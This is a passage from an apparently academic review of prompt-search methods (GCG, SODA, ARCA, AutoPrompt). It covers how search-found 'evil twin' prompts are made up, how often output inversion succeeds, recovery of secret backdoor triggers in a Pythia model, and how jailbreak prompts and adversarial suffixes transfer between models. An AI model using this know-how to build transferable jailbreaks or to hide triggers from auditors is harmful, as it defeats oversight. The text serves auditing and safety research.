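If GCG can miss the best of 64 prompts, its failure to find a prompt among 10⁴⁷ is weak evidence that none exists. Skapars and colleagues list three explanations for a failed inversion: the input doesn't exist, its length differs from the one the search assumed, or the search missed it. Jones and colleagues had the same problem with outputs that a model might never produce, so they also reported a success rate for only those outputs where at least one run of any method had found a prompt. By this measure, ARCA's success rate on three-token toxic comments with GPT-2 was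 58%, and AutoPrompt's was 29%. The measure makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show which of the excluded outputs the model can't produce.

The two-symbol models provide an example of each kind of failure. One task was to make the model write four brackets that balance, with 0 as an opening bracket and 1 as a closing one. With prompts of 50 symbols, every method scored about 0.12 on the coin model. That looks poor, but only two sequences of four brackets balance, and both have two of each symbol. A coin of bias p produces one of them with probability

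$$2p^2(1-p)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

As long as the model predicts coin flips, no prompt can get it above 0.125, so the searches had done almost as well as possible. On the Markov model, PPT scored about 0.02 at best and GCG scored 0.61, so the behaviour was available and PPT missed it. Without the calculated limit for the coin or the GCG result for the Markov chain, an auditor couldn't have told whether a low score was due to the model's limits or a failed search.

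For real models, the best one can usually do is estimate how often a search succeeds when there is something to find. If s is that success rate and q is the probability, before searching, that a suitable prompt exists, then after a failed search the probability is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}.$$

SODA finds about 90% of four-token random inputs to TinyStories within 1,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues infer that a failed search justifies 90% confidence that no four-token input produced the output. That is about right if the probability that a four-token input produced it was 50% before the search, since Bayes' rule then lowers it to 9%. If the probability was 90% before the search, it is still 47% afterwards. SODA finds only 0.2% of ten-token inputs to GPT-2 Small, so a failed search there barely changes the probability.

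Repeating a search helps less than its average success rate suggests, because difficult targets stay difficult from one run to the next. Suppose that a method finds half of all existing targets 90% of the time and never finds the other half. Its average success rate is 45%, but ten runs would all fail for about half of the targets. If each run had an independent 45% chance of finding any target, all ten would fail for only 0.25% of them. A second method that fails for different reasons therefore helps more than another ten runs of the first.

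The success rate also has to be measured on targets like the one the auditor is worried about, which can be planted. Skapars and colleagues ran SODA on a version of Pythia 1.4B whose makers had trained it to misbehave in response to secret trigger phrases, and recovered six of the exact triggers in under 1,000 steps each. But they gave the search the logits of the bad output. An auditor who doesn't yet know the hidden behaviour can't supply those logits, so the success rate on planted triggers would overstate the chance of finding an unknown one.

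## What the prompts found by search are made of

If semantic coherence guides a search, the prompts it finds should contain tokens related to the target. Many do, but this may be only because related tokens lower the loss. A search that tries random swaps and keeps the best would then find them too, without using the embedding table, so their presence does not by itself show that semantic coherence guided the search. Successful prompts with no related tokens would be clearer evidence against the claim. The random separators that improved text classification are one example, though the task was easy.

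### Copying the target

Often the simplest way to make a model write a token is to put that token in the prompt. One reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's post ran a prompt search with the target " 74" on a paragraph about COVID, letting the search change only some of the tokens. After a few changes, the paragraph contained phrases such as "infected Majesty the virus" and "moderate 74 illness", and the model gave " 74" a probability above 99.5%.

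The reader also made GPT-2 write "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a probability above 99% by changing 10% of the tokens. The search inserted "SolidGoldMagikarp" wherever it could. Penalising repetition made the task much harder in general, and the search never succeeded with this target under the penalty.

This informal testing took about an hour, but it shows how a search can succeed by putting the target in the prompt. Language models often repeat tokens from earlier in a text, whatever those tokens mean, so a prompt that contains its own target is not evidence of semantic coherence. Studies that ban the target from the prompt give a fairer test.

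### Unreadable prompts with readable parts

A search can also try to reproduce everything a model tends to write after a given prompt. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, had the chatbot Vicuna 7B write 100 responses to an ordinary prompt p\*, then used GCG to find another prompt p that made those responses as probable as possible. They measured how far the two prompts differ in effect by

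$$d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p^*}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big],$$

where d is a response to the original prompt. The distance is 0 if both prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of responses. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 the responses and asked it to guess the prompt. These are three of their examples, with the distances in brackets:

| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Readable parts of the prompt found by search |
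|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? (16.3) | "of", "stars" (4.4) |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? (19.4) | "aerate soil", "két", "ways" (3.7) |
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI? (14.0) | "problem", "caused", "use", "AI" (4.3) |

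The rest of each prompt was a jumble of fragments from several languages. Even so, a typical response was only about 80 times less likely under the jumbled prompt about stars than under the original, while it was about 12 million times less likely under GPT-4's fluent guess.

The words in these prompts didn't all come from the search. The most successful version of the method starts from GPT-4's guess, and the overlap suggests that these examples did too, so "stars" and "aerate soil" may be left over from the guesses. But the guesses don't contain "ways", "problem" or "két", which is Hungarian for "two". The search must have added these words, which is good evidence that it can find tokens related to the original prompt, even in another language. This isn't evidence that the embedding table led the search to them, since GPT-4's guess contained no "two" for "két" to be close to, although an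 intermediate prompt may have.

Searches that started from GPT-4's guess came closer to the original prompt than the guess itself in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for searches that started from arbitrary tokens. The strange fragments seem to be unnecessary. When Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens from the search, keeping only those that occurred in a collection of English text, the results were about as good. Penalising improbable text produced more fluent prompts, but they matched the original less well.

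### Rare words and final punctuation

Three of the same researchers, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), later studied what such prompts are made of more systematically in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They ran the search on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families. They also trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of 46,137 whole words, so that the prompts found for it would contain no word fragments.

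They measured a token's influence by deleting it and seeing how much the prompt's effect changed:

$$s_i = d_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{-i})$$

Here $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without token i. One token usually had far more influence than the others. In models without chat training, this was most often a punctuation mark. Nouns were the largest group at the other ranks. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern, so it isn't peculiar to search. These are the three most influential tokens in two pairs of prompts, the first from the story model and the second from Pythia 1.4B:

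| Original prompt | In the original | In the prompt found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Tom was nice and they played together in the grass. | "." (14.80), "Tom" (7.65), "played" (2.13) | "." (16.23), "Bee" (2.75), "dancers" (0.74) |
| Construct a web address for a book recommendation website. | "." (4.00), "Construct" (2.04), "book" (1.74) | "?)." (3.68), "URL" (2.65), `:**` (0.77) |

The full stop matters because without it the model finishes the current sentence instead of starting a new one, which changes everything that follows. This has little to do with the topic, so a search that matches the original's effect has to get the ending right, even if it uses tokens unrelated to Tom or the grass.

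The examples also show that a prompt is easy to misread. The prompt found for the first sentence contains the related token "Tom", but "Tom" has less influence than "dancers". In the second example, the related token is "URL", another term for a web address, and it has nearly as much influence as the punctuation. A reader who looked only for related words would count both examples as evidence of semantic coherence.

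For the story model and Pythia 1.4B, Melamed and colleagues could also check how common each token was in the training text. Most tokens in the prompts found by search were rarer than those in natural prompts, and they were used more evenly. They measured evenness as the entropy of the token frequencies divided by its maximum, so 1 means every token is equally common. It rose from 0.71 for natural prompts to 0.90 for prompts found by search with the story model, and from 0.80 to 0.93 with Pythia.

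The 2025 study suggests that rare tokens may be under-trained and give the search a stronger signal. A simpler explanation is that any search that draws widely from the vocabulary will use many rare tokens, because most of the vocabulary is rare in ordinary text. If the token of rank r occurs in proportion to 1/r, the 100 most common of 50,000 tokens make up about 46% of the text but only 0.2% of the vocabulary. Comparing the prompts with random tokens, or with prompts from a search without gradients, would show whether using the gradient makes the search more likely to choose rare tokens.

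If it does, that would be hard to reconcile with Rumbelow and Watkins's explanation. The embeddings of rare tokens get few updates in training, so they should have less semantic order than those of common words.

### Keywords, fillers and the last token

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what each token in a prompt contributes, using six Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each model, they used a version of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made it write an exact continuation of about eight tokens. The main results come from 208 prompts for Pythia 6.9B.

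First they deleted tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same. At least one token could be removed from 73.2% of the prompts, and those prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. The share of prompts that could be shortened ranged from 27% for OLMo 7B Instruct to 86% for Pythia 12B. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but 24.1% of the tokens that remained. Some of the unnecessary tokens may be there only because the search has to fill all ten positions.

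The last token could almost never be removed. It often fits naturally with the start of the continuation, as when a prompt ends in "where" and the model continues "he was arrested". Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the last token and the first token of the continuation form a pair about as common as those in natural text. The search therefore finds a plausible transition into the continuation, which depends more on what tends to follow a token than on which tokens have similar meanings.

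Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each token in the shortened prompts with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303, but the median was 15. Tokens with many substitutes act as fillers, since something must occupy that position but almost any name, number or fragment will do. Tokens with few substitutes act as keywords, and their substitutes tend to have related meanings. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

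These keywords are the best evidence in found prompts for the kind of structure that Rumbelow and Watkins had in mind. If a model responds to "Ireland" and "Irish" in the same way, a search needs to find only one of them. But the researchers measured similarity with fastText, a separate table of word vectors built partly from spelling. "Ireland" and "Irish" are similar in spelling as well as meaning, and they may or may not be neighbours in Pythia's own table. There are also few substitutes to find, since 15 are only 0.15% of the tokens tried.

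Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Among the replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, modestly more than the 48% for the original token.

Related words also aren't enough without the right order. Shuffling a prompt produced a continuation that had almost nothing in common with the original, even when the last token stayed in place.

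This account seems to conflict with the 2023 study by Melamed and colleagues, which tested whether the strange tokens could be ignored. They replaced tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, and this usually changed the effect of an optimised prompt more than that of a natural one. They concluded that even the strange tokens matter.

The two results are compatible, though, because a replacement can shift the probabilities of many responses, which the 2023 measure would detect, without changing the model's single most likely continuation. Many tokens can also substitute for a filler, but a placeholder may not be one of them. Both studies found natural prompts less sensitive to changes in their tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in natural prompts without changing the continuation, compared with about 20% in optimised ones. The natural prompts were about four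 times as long, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Whether better prompts are more meaningful

If meaning helps a prompt work, the most effective prompts should be the most closely related to their task. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues tested this in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023). They used AutoPrompt to search for five-token prompts that would make models complete 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. They then used fastText to compare each prompt with one that a person had written for the same kind of fact, and with others written for different kinds.

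Prompts from BERT were clearly closer to the matching human prompt, but those from GPT-2 Medium were not significantly closer. Across six sets of prompts, similarity to the human prompts correlated above 0.9 with accuracy on the model used in the search. That correlation rests on only six points, though, and the models differed greatly in how well they did the task. BERT may have produced more accurate and more meaningful prompts because it was trained to fill in blanks. The weak result for GPT-2 is still notable because Rumbelow and Watkins based their claim about semantic coherence on GPT's token set.

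### Prompts that work on other models

A prompt that exploits some accident of one model's embedding table should fail on other models, whereas one that relies on the meaning of words might still work. The 2023 AutoPrompt study tried prompts from one model on others. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model tested | Prompts found on BERT Base | Prompts found on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 50.1% | 50.1% |
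| BERT Large | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa Large | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| T5 Large | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.3% | 15.4% |

Most models did worse with BERT's prompts than with their own, but GPT-2 XL did slightly better. To find prompts that transfer more widely, Rakotonirina and colleagues used BERT to generate candidates and T5 to select among them. This raised the average accuracy over 15 models from 26.9% to 29.5%. The resulting prompts contained more real words but were less similar to the human prompts, so greater similarity in meaning doesn't explain their wider success.

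Later models often responded to prompts found using other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's unreadable prompts to other models and had GPT-4 grade the responses. GPT-4 itself answered 62 of the original questions faithfully, Gemini Pro 75 and Claude 3 Haiku 36. Vicuna 7B answered only 71, so some of the failures came from the prompts themselves. A model could also have answered some prompts by recognising words such as "aerate soil". In a smaller test with older models, Jones and colleagues tried 100 of ARCA's three-token prompts for GPT-2 on GPT-3. Half produced the same first token, but only 4% produced the same two-token output.

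Unreadable text can also carry factual content between models. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models answering questions about such text kept 82.0% of their usual accuracy on one test and 61.6% on another.

Hard prompts may transfer because models arrange their tokens in similar ways, as Lee and colleagues found for some models within a family, but they can also transfer without this similarity. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute the same function with differently arranged internal vectors, much like the effect of the matrix A on an embedding table. Every text has the same effect on both networks, so a prompt found on one works equally well on the other.

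A change to the vectors themselves transfers poorly if the second network's vectors are a random rotation of the first's. It acts on the second network like a change in a random direction, so it keeps very little of its effect, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts mostly failed on independently developed models but worked on fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, whose internal vectors were very similar. Similar geometry therefore matters for transferring soft prompts but isn't necessary for transferring hard ones.

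Hard prompts may be more likely to transfer between models with similar internal representations. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models and found that a prompt's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two represented ordinary prompts similarly. Training one model on another's harmless responses increased both similarity and transfer. But the training also gave the models shared data and made their behaviour more similar, so the experiment can't show whether the representations, the data or the behaviour caused the increase in transfer.

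*AnchorRep* (2026) proposes a defence that pushes a model's internal representations away from those of other models to reduce transfer. Like the work by Angell and colleagues, it concerns vectors deeper in the network than the embedding table. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that shifts along certain internal directions strongly predict whether added text will transfer, while similarity in meaning between the prompts it is added to predicts this only weakly.

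Shared training data does not fully explain how well prompts transfer between models. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same order, yet Melamed and colleagues found that prompts worked well when moved from a larger model to a smaller one and less well in the other direction.

None of these studies separates the geometry of the embedding table from the data that produced it. An experiment could do so by training two models on the same text, one with an ordinary input table and one with a frozen random table like Bochkov's, and testing whether prompts found by search on one work on the other. If the prompts transferred as well as they do between two ordinary models, a shared arrangement of tokens could not explain the transfer.
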